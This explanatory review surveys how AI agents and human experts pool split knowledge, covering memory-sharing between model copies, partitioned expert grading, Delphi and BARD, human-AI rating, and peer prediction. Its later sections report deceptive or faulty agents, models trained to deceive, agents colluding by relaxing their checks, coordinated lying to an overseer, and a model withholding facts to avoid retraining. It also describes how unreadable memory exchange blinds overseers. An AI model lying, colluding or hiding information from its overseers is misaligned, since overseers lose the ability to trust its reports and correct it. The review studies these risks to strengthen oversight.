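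In the main experiment, two copies each read one half and then reasoned further without writing any words. A third copy answered from their joined memories. Placing one memory after the other gave scores between 77% and 91%, depending on the order and the other settings, and nobody could tell in advance which order would be better. Baquero and Brito sort the memories by the average size of certain keys, so the result no longer depends on which arrives first. This gave scores of 93% to 94% when the first two copies knew the question, and 85% to 86% when they didn't.

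Merging memories worked, but plain text did better on one set of real questions about several documents, where merged memories scored seven points lower on a measure of word overlap with the right answer. On another set, the two were about equal. Baquero and Brito also report that with more than two fragments, merging puts the memories side by side but doesn't by itself get the model to combine them.

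### How the designs compare

| Design | Does it beat one model with every fact? | What does it cost? | Can people read the exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consilience* | Yes, 83% against 70% | At least 20 calls per round with four agents | Yes |
| ReGround | No, 74% against 87%, though the single model saw no false facts | Extra checks of agents and of each shared fact | Yes |
| Tree of Agents | Not tested with the same model | About 25 calls per question with DeepSeek-V3 | Yes |
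| AgentFugue | Not tested, since agents had to find the facts | A second agent and a trained hub | Yes |
| Translated memories | Yes, 56% against 36%, after training for the task | Messages of 27 to 30 megabytes and an adapter for each pair of models | No |
| Merged memories | No, 85% to 94% against 100% | 16 megabytes for a text of under a kilobyte | No |

The two clear wins both involved an advantage besides pooling, extra calls in one case and extra training in the other. They therefore don't show that splitting facts among models is better than putting them together, but they do show that models can do better than they do from a single reading of all the facts. On generated travel-planning tasks, models that saw everyone's preferences at once chose the right plan only 37% of the time, compared with 50% for groups that took turns and 67% for the best guided groups.

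Passing memories saves computation because the sender doesn't have to write a message and the receiver doesn't have to read one. When an 8-billion-parameter model helped a 4-billion-parameter one, Chen and colleagues estimated about 8 trillion operations per question with memories and 34 trillion with written messages. But the memories were several thousand times larger than the written messages, and the estimate leaves out running the adapter and sending the data.

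### What an overseer loses when the exchange is unreadable

When agents exchange text, an overseer can see that nobody mentioned the fire near the tunnel, or that a message left out the error code. When they exchange memories instead, the overseer sees only the final answer. If it is wrong, the overseer can't easily tell whether the relevant fact never reached the receiver or reached it but had no effect. Better disclosure fixes only the first of these faults.

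The overseer also can't check the record for errors unrelated to the current question. ReGround can remove a false fact from shared notes because someone can compare each sentence in the notes with a source. A joined memory has no separate entry for "the order was for type A" to look up and correct.

Keeping the documents that each sender read helps somewhat, because the overseer can check them, though not what the receiver took from them. This doesn't work for the reasoning in Baquero and Brito's experiment, because that reasoning never existed as text. Asking the receiver to write down what it learned produces a readable account, but the account is another output of the model that the overseer is trying to check. For important questions, these losses seem to outweigh the benefit of using less computation, particularly as the evidence that memories convey more than text is weak.

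### When one prompt is enough

If the facts are short and the overseer is allowed to see them all, the simplest design is to have every agent hand over all its facts and give them to one model. Each HiddenBench task would fit on a page or two. If the model is weak, the overseer can use the saved effort to ask it several times or have it list the evidence for each option first.

Sometimes there is too much text for one model to handle. GPT-4o can take in 128,000 tokens, and the longer novels that Yu and colleagues used average more than 200,000. Newer models accept more, but a long search can produce more text than any of them can use well. It then makes sense for agents to exchange notes, as long as they keep the originals for others to consult, as both Tree of Agents and AgentFugue do.

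None of these designs solves the problem of privacy. In the text designs, agents reveal their facts to the whole group. Baquero and Brito suggest using memories for organizations that prepare their data separately and don't see one another's questions. But C could answer questions that nobody had asked when A and B formed their memories, so the memories must contain much of what was in the documents. Someone who isn't allowed to share a patient's file shouldn't share a model's memory of it either. If the overseer needs only a yes or no, a trusted program could compare the two facts and report only the answer. For the connectors, it would report whether the types match without naming them.

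The remaining obstacle is that an agent may be unable to put a fact into words, because it holds the fact as a pattern in thousands of sensor readings or only in its weights. Sharing internal states might help most in these cases, but these experiments don't test that, because both started from facts that somebody had already written down.

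## How can human experts who each know a part supervise a model?

A specialist who can't answer a question may still know that one of the proposed answers is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, can often tell that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how an overseer can use these judgments to grade an AI model on questions that no single expert can answer.

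### Grading a model by what experts rule out

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with K options, and each option falls in a different specialist's field. For each question, the overseer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A "yes" gives the overseer the right answer, and a "no" rules out one option. Yin and colleagues call a "no" a complementary label, but "rule-out" is a safer name here because "complement" has an unrelated meaning in economics.

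Take only the questions that produced a rule-out, and count a hit whenever the model had chosen the option that the specialist rejected. A right answer can never be a hit. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and because the overseer picked the specialist at random, the specialist is equally likely to have rejected any of these. A model with accuracy A therefore has a hit rate of

h = (1 − A)/(K − 1), so A = 1 − (K − 1)h.

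With four options and 60 hits in 1,000 questions, the hit rate is 6% and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.06, or 82%. The overseer gets this estimate without learning the right answer to any question.

The specialist must be chosen at random. If the experts decided which option to reject, they would tend to pick an obviously wrong one, which the model would also avoid. This would produce few hits and make the estimate too high.

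Rule-outs also give a less precise estimate than right answers do. The variance of the estimate from n rule-outs is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, which in this example means a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. With 1,000 right answers, it would be 2.4 points. To match the precision of one right answer, an overseer needs

1 + (K − 2)/A

rule-outs, or about 3.4 here. With 16 options and a model that is right only 22% of the time, the number rises to about 65.

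The overseer also gets some confirmed answers, because a randomly chosen specialist is the right one for one question in K. With four options, 1,000 rule-outs come with about 333 confirmed answers. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates, weighting the more precise one more heavily, which would reduce the margin in this example to about 3 points.

### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, using small models from OpenAI. The table shows the average estimate from three runs and its typical standard error. Each estimate used 300 labels, or 120 for the science questions.

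| Test | Options | Accuracy on the whole test | Estimate from right answers | Estimate from as many rule-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 |
| Medical exams | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6% ± 2.9 | 48.4% ± 7.7 |

The estimates center on roughly the right values, and the errors are about as large as the formula predicts. The same was true on a harder test, in which a model had to match Japanese financial reports to 16 industries. Even with 15 rule-outs for every right answer, the estimate from rule-outs had a standard error of 5.9 points, compared with 2.9 for the estimate from right answers.

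These results confirm the arithmetic, but they provide little evidence about real experts. A program generated every rule-out from the answer key, so the simulated cardiologist never made a mistake, and no two fields overlapped.

The same signal can help improve a system. Yin and colleagues used ADAS and AFlow, two programs that search for better workflows (sequences of prompts that a model follows to answer a question). The programs normally score each workflow against known answers, but here they used rule-outs instead. The best workflows scored 47.2% on the science questions, 88.1% on mathematics and 68.9% on sorting medical abstracts by disease, better than seven workflows that people had designed. The comparison doesn't include the same search with known answers, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by using the weaker signal.

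Luck probably played a part too. The search had only 88 practice questions in science, so by the formula each workflow's estimated accuracy had a standard error of about 12 points. ADAS also gave quite different results depending on whether it scored workflows by the share of rule-outs they avoided or by the accuracy calculated from that share (47.2% and 42.4% in science, 61.6% and 67.8% on the abstracts). The two measures always rank workflows in the same order, so the difference in results must come from chance or from how the size of the scores affects the search program. Yin and colleagues instead attribute it to the greater variance of the calculated accuracy.

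### When elimination works

If three of four specialists each reject their own option for the same question, the fourth option must be right, although none of the three could have named it alone. This is joint knowledge in the strict sense, but the accuracy estimate doesn't draw it out because it uses only one specialist per question.

An overseer who wants the answers can ask one specialist after another until only one option is left. This takes an average of 2.25 queries per question with four options and 8.4 with 16, according to a calculation original to this reference. Grading a model can also take fewer queries this way than with single queries spread over different questions. In the example with 16 options and 22% accuracy, it takes about 13 single queries to match the precision of one right answer, even counting the occasional confirmations. With four options and 82% accuracy, the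 two methods need about the same number of queries.

Elimination requires a complete list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest using their method to find bugs, by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product to confirm that the bug isn't in theirs. But some bugs come from two parts that each work as designed and fail only in combination. Every engineer could truthfully say their part works, and the overseer would then blame whichever part they hadn't asked about.

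The method also requires each expert to be able to rule out at least one possible answer. Ann, who saw the order, can't rule out either "match" or "no match", and neither can Ben, who saw the part. If the overseer lists the four combinations of types instead, Ann and Ben can each rule out two, which leaves only the true one.

A suitable list is harder to find for the evacuation task in HiddenBench, where neither the agent who knows about the river nor the one who knows about the dam can alone rule out the city across the bridge. Experts with facts like these have to exchange more than yes-or-no answers.

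### The Delphi method

Researchers have long used structured group procedures for this, and one of the best known is the Delphi method. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) lists its defining features. Participants stay anonymous, so that powerful or stubborn people have less influence. They answer, see the others' answers, and can then revise their own. Someone, often a facilitator who contributes no opinions, then combines the answers.

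*Individuals vs. BARD* reports, citing 1991 work by Rowe and colleagues, that Delphi has generally done better than free discussion or averaging everyone's first answers. Those results cover short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, where people often hold overlapping evidence and make different errors. They don't show that Delphi can combine facts that are split among different people.

Whether Delphi can draw out this joint knowledge depends on what the participants share. If the facilitator circulates only probabilities, Ann and Ben will each see 50% and have no reason to revise. If they also write down their reasons, "type A was ordered" comes out in the first round. Delphi may have an advantage over ordinary discussion because people write their answers before hearing anyone else's. In human hidden-profile experiments, discussion tends to stay on facts everyone already knows.

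### Building a shared causal network

BARD, a system funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, combines Delphi with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables influence which and a table giving the probabilities for each variable. Once people fill in the tables, software calculates what any combination of evidence implies.

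*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a swimmer, Sam, who fails a drug test. About 1% of swimmers cheat. The test catches 95% of cheats and gives a false alarm for 2% of everyone else. The Bayesian network updates the probability that Sam cheated with each new fact.

| Evidence so far | Chance that Sam cheated |
|---|---|
| Sam is a swimmer | 1% |
| Sample A is positive | 32.4% |
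| Sample B is also positive | 95.8% |
| Sam was taking a permitted medicine that can trigger the test | 49.2% |

The medicine is a complement. It affects only the test results, so someone who knew about it but not about the tests would have no new reason to suspect or clear Sam. For someone who knew about the tests, it would cut the probability almost in half. The laboratory could supply one part of the network and Sam's doctor the other, and neither would have to work out what the two parts imply together. The connector example has the same structure, with arrows from the ordered type and the delivered type to "match".

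A BARD team works in six steps: exploring the problem, choosing variables, drawing arrows, setting probabilities, testing the network on particular scenarios and writing a report. At each step, members must publish their own attempt before they can see anyone else's. They can then discuss and revise their attempts, and a facilitator may merge them into a group version.

The main test compared 25 teams using BARD with 58 people who worked alone using ordinary office software. Both groups worked on three problems over five weeks, and two of the problems had two parts. The people working alone also learned the best pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. Markers awarded points for correct probabilities and for specific observations in the written reports.

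| Problem | Points available | Average for people alone | Average for BARD teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The teams' lead was very large, at 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individual scores, depending on the problem. The kernel problem tests whether people lower the probability of one cause when they learn of another, as with Sam's medicine. The cyberattack problem tests whether they mistakenly count overlapping evidence twice, as summing log-odds does.

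But the experiment provides little evidence about pooling knowledge. Every participant read the same problem statement, so nobody had a fact that the others lacked. The experiment also had no groups working without BARD, though *Individuals vs. BARD* calls it highly unlikely that such groups would have done better.

Teams also had an advantage that doesn't require pooling knowledge, because about five active members produced each final report. If individual scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of five people working alone will on average score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best report could therefore explain much of the difference, if teams could always recognize it.

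Two other experiments tested parts of the system. In one, people working alone with BARD outperformed those using a word processor by 0.8 standard deviations, so building the network helps even without a group. In the other, people drew a network, saw several that supposedly came from teammates, and revised their own, which improved by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. The experimenters had selected the networks they showed from those of earlier participants.

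Specialists who know different things have also built such networks. *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* describes the process with medical experts. They usually have no training in these methods, so a modeler helps them express what they know and points out important gaps. Pointing out gaps is especially useful when knowledge is split among the experts, because someone who sees the whole diagram can notice that a variable has no source and ask who knows about it.

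### Networks of clinicians

*Experimental evidence for structured information-sharing networks reducing medical errors* (Centola, Becker and Aysola, 2023) tested a much simpler exchange on 2,941 practicing clinicians. Each read a short description of a patient, estimated the risk of a bad outcome and chose a treatment, then had two chances to revise. In each of 56 trials, the experimenters linked 40 clinicians in an anonymous network, where each saw the average risk estimate of four others before revising. In each of 28 control trials, 40 clinicians revised alone.

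On a scale where 100% is a perfect estimate, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 81.3% in the networks and from 76.8% to 79.3% in the control groups. The share of clinicians who chose the right treatment rose by 7.3 percentage points in the networks and 4.3 in the control groups, although the clinicians never saw one another's treatment choices.

Most of the benefit went to the clinicians who started out furthest from the truth. In the least accurate quarter, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 62.9% in the networks and from 47.2% to 55.9% in the control groups. The most accurate quarter lost about three percentage points in both. Centola and colleagues attribute the improvement to the clinicians with accurate estimates, who revised them less and so kept pulling the averages toward the truth.

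Everyone in a trial read the same description of the patient, so the clinicians differed in their opinions and medical knowledge. For six of the seven cases, the right answer came from published guidelines. A clinician who knew the guideline could have answered alone, so this is closer to spreading one expert's knowledge than to combining partial knowledge.

### Combining human and AI judgments

People and AI systems can also supervise a model together. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that the two have different strengths and weaknesses, so a good combination should judge AI outputs better than either alone. They propose two methods. In hybridization, people and an AI rater judge items separately, and a rule decides whose judgment to use for each one. In rater assistance, an AI helps a person judge, for example by pointing out flaws.

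Bridgers and colleagues argue, in part, that people will remain the source of information about what people value, however capable AI becomes. One reader objected that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee would never need to meet. They replied that someone would still have to check those predictions by asking people.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgment, and its confidence was the share of valid judgments that matched it. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the hybrid used the majority verdict of several people instead.

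| Who judges | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Hybrid | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Hybrid, with people who saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The hybrid beat the AI because people, though worse overall, were better on the sentences where the AI was unsure. The 89.3% figure is slightly inflated because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using results on the same sentences, but the hybrid also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

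Raters' accuracy depended heavily on what the AI showed them. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with none. Only search results with quotations from the pages found, shown without a verdict or reasoning, clearly raised accuracy on the uncertain sentences. When the AI's own verdict was right, this evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing arguments, as in a short debate, made no clear difference in either case.

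In a later round with the same pool of raters, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made raters less accurate. By then, unassisted individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Practice may also explain some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the people who saw the evidence in that comparison rated after the unassisted group. The comparison of different kinds of help is more reliable because its unassisted group rated during the same period.

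In this task, people and the AI could search the same web, so neither had facts unavailable to the other. The facts an overseer needs may be split more sharply between them. For example, whether a plan is acceptable can depend on effects that only the AI has worked out and on wishes that only the people affected know.

Hybridization can't answer such a question because it always uses either the AI's verdict or the person's. In the connector example, an AI that had read only the order would be 50% confident and pass the question to a person who had seen only the part and would also have to guess. Assistance can work if the AI shows the person the order, because the person can then compare it with the part. If they exchanged only predictions, as in the protocol that Collina and colleagues designed, both would stay at 50%.

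## What if a participant errs, lies or holds back?

If Ann misreads the order form, the verdict on the connectors will be wrong, however carefully Ben examines the part. When the answer depends on every fact, the overseer has no spare evidence for correcting a mistake.

### How errors build up

Suppose an answer depends on whether the number of true facts among n is even or odd, as the connector question does with n = 2. Each fact has one holder, who reports it wrongly with probability e, independently of the others. Two wrong reports cancel out, so the answer is right whenever the number of wrong reports is even. The probability of this is

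(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2.

With an error rate of 10%, the answer is right 82% of the time for two facts, 66% for five and less than 51% for twenty. The overseer can do better by finding several holders of each fact and having them vote on it, as long as they make different mistakes. The table uses the same error rate and also shows the effect of one person who always reports the opposite of the truth. Its figures are original to this reference.

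| Arrangement | People | Right if all are honest | Right if one always lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people report the same fact | 5 | 99% | 95% |
| Five facts, one holder each | 5 | 66% | 30% |
| Five facts, three holders each | 15 | 87% | 75% |
| Five facts, five holders each | 25 | 96% | 92% |

Any method that lets one participant's fact change the answer also lets one participant's false statement change it. A majority vote among many participants is safer because a single vote rarely changes the result, but for the same reason a fact that only one participant knows is unlikely to affect it.

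### Faulty members in groups of models

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent at a time into six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors, or inserted errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% when the agents worked in a chain, 10.5% when they talked as equals and 5.5% when one agent ranked above the others. Huang and colleagues attribute the smallest drop to the top agent's ability to compare several versions of the same work.

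They also tried telling agents to challenge one another and adding an inspector to correct every message. In a three-agent programming team, a faulty agent cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two remedies together brought it back to 75.0. But an inspector can find a bug by reading the code, and can't check a claim like "type A was ordered" without seeing the order. Even with code, a false comment that the bug had been fixed misled all six systems.

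Groups can tolerate many more bad members when each honest member can find the answer alone. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups solving school mathematics problems tolerated up to six malicious members out of seven.

Computer scientists call a member that may send any message at all a Byzantine fault. In the classical theory, N members can reach agreement despite B such faults if N ≥ 3B + 1, so four members can tolerate one. But Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that language models often failed to agree on a number even when all of them were honest, mostly because they ran out of time or stalled. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) restored agreement by adding classical filters, which typically discard the most extreme values. Such filters suit a group that only needs to settle on a number, but they would be a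 poor choice for a hidden profile, where the report that differs most from the others may be the one that matters.

### One liar among the witnesses

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of lying when the facts were actually split among the participants. They used 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. For each story, five copies of a model each knew part of the sequence, and together they knew enough to work out where the object ended up. Exactly two copies saw the last move. In one condition all five were honest, and in the other, one of those two lied.

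Across GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, at least three of the other four agents found the right place in 72.5% of honest runs, but in only 14.2% of runs with a liar. Grok-4.5 did best of the three models in honest runs but worst when one agent lied, so its skill at pooling honest reports didn't protect it from false ones.

Yan and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with the key witness removed before the discussion. When that witness left without testifying, the absence did little harm. The others still found the right place in 93 of the 120 stories, because the second witness had seen it too. When the witness lied once and then left, they found it in only 37, close to the 31 when the liar stayed to argue.

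The agents sometimes had good reason to believe the liar. In a third of the stories, the liar invented another move after the real last one. The honest witness's account didn't contradict this, so an agent with no reason to suspect a lie should believe the more recent report. These lies did the most harm. The models also ran with little or no reasoning, and might have been more careful if they had reasoned more.

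The group became more cautious when three observers with no evidence of their own joined the discussion. Wrong majorities fell by 90%, but right ones also became rarer. An overseer who prefers no answer to a wrong one would still benefit.

### Agents that hide their disagreement

Agents may also keep quiet without any intent to deceive. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group in which most members start out wrong. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides this with probability c. An agent that has repeated the majority's answer comes to hold it with probability a. Agents that speak their mind sometimes reconsider when they see others disagree, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them toward the truth. While only a few agents are right, each round multiplies their number by about

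1 − ca + (1 − c)γ,

so their number grows only if c is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is about 55%. If agents hide 40% of their disagreements, the number who are right grows by 16% a round, and if they hide 70%, it shrinks by 17%.

In tests with nine models, discussion helped less the further a group was above its threshold. This held for three of four task sets, including HiddenBench. Agents hid less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Reasoning models hid less disagreement than GPT-4o-mini but mostly shared evidence for their own answers. GPT-4o-mini, though weaker, more often revealed enough evidence and gained more from discussion.

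The formula predicts recovery only if somebody is right at the start, because zero multiplied by any growth rate is still zero, and when knowledge is joint, nobody starts out right. Mansuri and colleagues note that groups recovered more often than the model predicts, and did so when hidden clues were revealed, which the model doesn't account for. When the facts are split among agents, an overseer should therefore worry more about whether they state their facts than about whether they voice their disagreement.

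### Rewarding honesty without knowing the truth

An overseer who eventually learns the outcome can score reports against it. When the outcome never becomes known, the overseer can use peer prediction, which scores each participant's report against other participants' reports. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) traces the method to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser in 2005. In an example from *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), two people label pictures as cats or tigers. Under a suitable payment rule, an honest person earns 0.54 on average, a lazy person earns 0 and a liar loses 0.74.

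Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Their slides present the problem as "evaluating expertise as a layperson". Like Kong's rule for the two weather forecasters, the slides start from the idea that an overseer who can't judge the answers can still look for the person who predicts others better than they predict her.

Qiu and colleagues ask Ann and Ben only for their answers and leave predicting those answers to a third party, because Ann could exploit a scheme that asked them for both. If she and Ben were each rewarded for predicting the other well and for being hard to predict, she could predict Ben honestly and answer the question itself at random.

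1. Every participant answers the question.
2. The overseer picks one participant as the source and another as the target. A separate model, the predictor, says how likely the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then with it.
3. The source earns ln(second probability) − ln(first probability).
4. The overseer repeats this for every pair, with several predictors if possible, and adds up the scores.
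5. The predictors can earn a reward for accurate probabilities.

If Ann's answer raises the predictor's probability for Ben's answer from 20% to 60%, she scores ln 3, or about 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 10%, she loses 0.69. Answering at random no longer benefits her, because it doesn't help the predictor.

The guarantee comes from *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023). If all participants and predictors share the same prior, nobody gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward. Some equilibria give the same reward, such as one in which everybody consistently swaps "yes" and "no".

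Qiu and colleagues extend the guarantee to people with different priors, provided there are enough participants and predictors. By their formula, with four possible answers and moderate differences between priors, about 1,500 of each would be enough to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability. Their main experiments used four participants and one predictor, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes from the experimental results rather than this theorem.

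Those results are encouraging but uneven. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. When an honest and a deceptive copy of one model answered the same questions, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of them, depending on the models.

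Larger predictors were often worse. Scores from a predictor with half a billion parameters correlated with correctness at 0.19, while scores from one with 7 billion correlated at −0.16. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor has to rely more on the source. The correlation between scores and accuracy also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 across mathematics topics but −0.56 for general knowledge.

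### Does peer prediction reward a fact that is useless alone?

Ann's report of the ordered type doesn't help an uninformed predictor guess what Ben will say about the part, so she gets no reward whether she tells the truth, lies or sends an empty message. In general, such schemes reward each participant for how much their report reveals about the others' reports, as *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) explains, and independent facts reveal nothing about them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a participant who knows she is the only one with a fact has no incentive to report it. In a hidden profile, the scheme would reward people for repeating what everyone already knows.

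One way around this is to give the predictor private information of its own, as Schoenebeck and Yu do. Their guarantee requires only that a report be useful to a predictor who has that information. Suppose the predictor has run a quick test of whether the connectors match, and the test is right 70% of the time. Once the predictor hears that type A was ordered, it can predict Ben's report with 70% confidence. The other way is to find a second witness to the order. The amounts below are again original to this reference.

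| How the overseer scores Ann's report | Ann earns if honest | Ann earns if she names the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Against Ben's report, with an uninformed predictor | 0 | 0 |
| Against Ben's report, with a predictor whose test is 70% reliable | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| Against a second witness to the order, if both misread it 10% of the time | 0.22 | −0.75 |

In the second row, a weak clue about the answer gives Ann and Ben a reason to report facts that fully determine it. In the third row, the redundancy that corrects honest mistakes also gives participants a reason to tell the truth.

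If the overseer can occasionally check a fact directly, peer prediction may be unnecessary. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies a simpler rule that compares a random sample of reports with a trusted evaluator's and pays a fixed amount for the rest. The paper shows that this rule gives stronger incentives with fewer checks than many peer-prediction schemes. It also works when only one participant holds a fact, so an overseer who can pull a few order forms from the files should probably try this rule first.

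### When participants share a goal or coordinate

If all participants want the overseer to get the right answer, they have no reason to lie or save facts for later. They can still misread a form or fail to realize that a fact matters, so redundancy and direct questions are still useful.

A shared goal that conflicts with the overseer's is more dangerous. If Ann and Ben both want a verdict of "match", they can agree to always report type A. Peer prediction doesn't reliably stop such agreements. Qiu and colleagues found that, with a 7-billion-parameter predictor, liars scored higher than honest participants when at least half of a group of four were lying. A much smaller predictor worked better, but the researchers regard collusion as unsolved.

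Participants can also coordinate on something irrelevant. Suppose the two witnesses to the order agree to say "type A" for even-numbered orders and "type B" for odd ones. A predictor that sees only their reports will learn that they always agree, and each witness will earn 0.69 per order, three times as much as they would for reading honestly but imperfectly. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each report depends only on what that participant privately observed.

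Models can gradually start to collude without any plan to deceive. In *PROVE* (2026), agents checked each other's work and received feedback only on outcomes. After a rejection, they often concluded that they should relax the checking rule, and their collusion rate was 65%. Training that rewarded verified evidence cut the rate to 1%, with no detectable loss of performance.

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, covers several of these problems. It calls for ways to predict what strategic models will choose to reveal, and for mechanisms that would make them reveal more. One proposal is to restrict the form of a message so that even a model trying to mislead its overseer does best by revealing some information. The agenda also raises the possibility that a model that knows its reports will affect how developers modify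 it in training may withhold a fact to avoid being changed, even when the payment rule favors disclosure.

AISI also wants to know what "independent" must mean when a protocol relies on independent models. For the methods here, it means at least two things. Voting on each fact works best when the holders' mistakes are unrelated. Peer prediction needs reports that are related because the participants observed related facts, not because they agreed on what to say. Two copies of one model could violate both conditions without communicating, by misreading a form in the same way or telling the same convenient lie.
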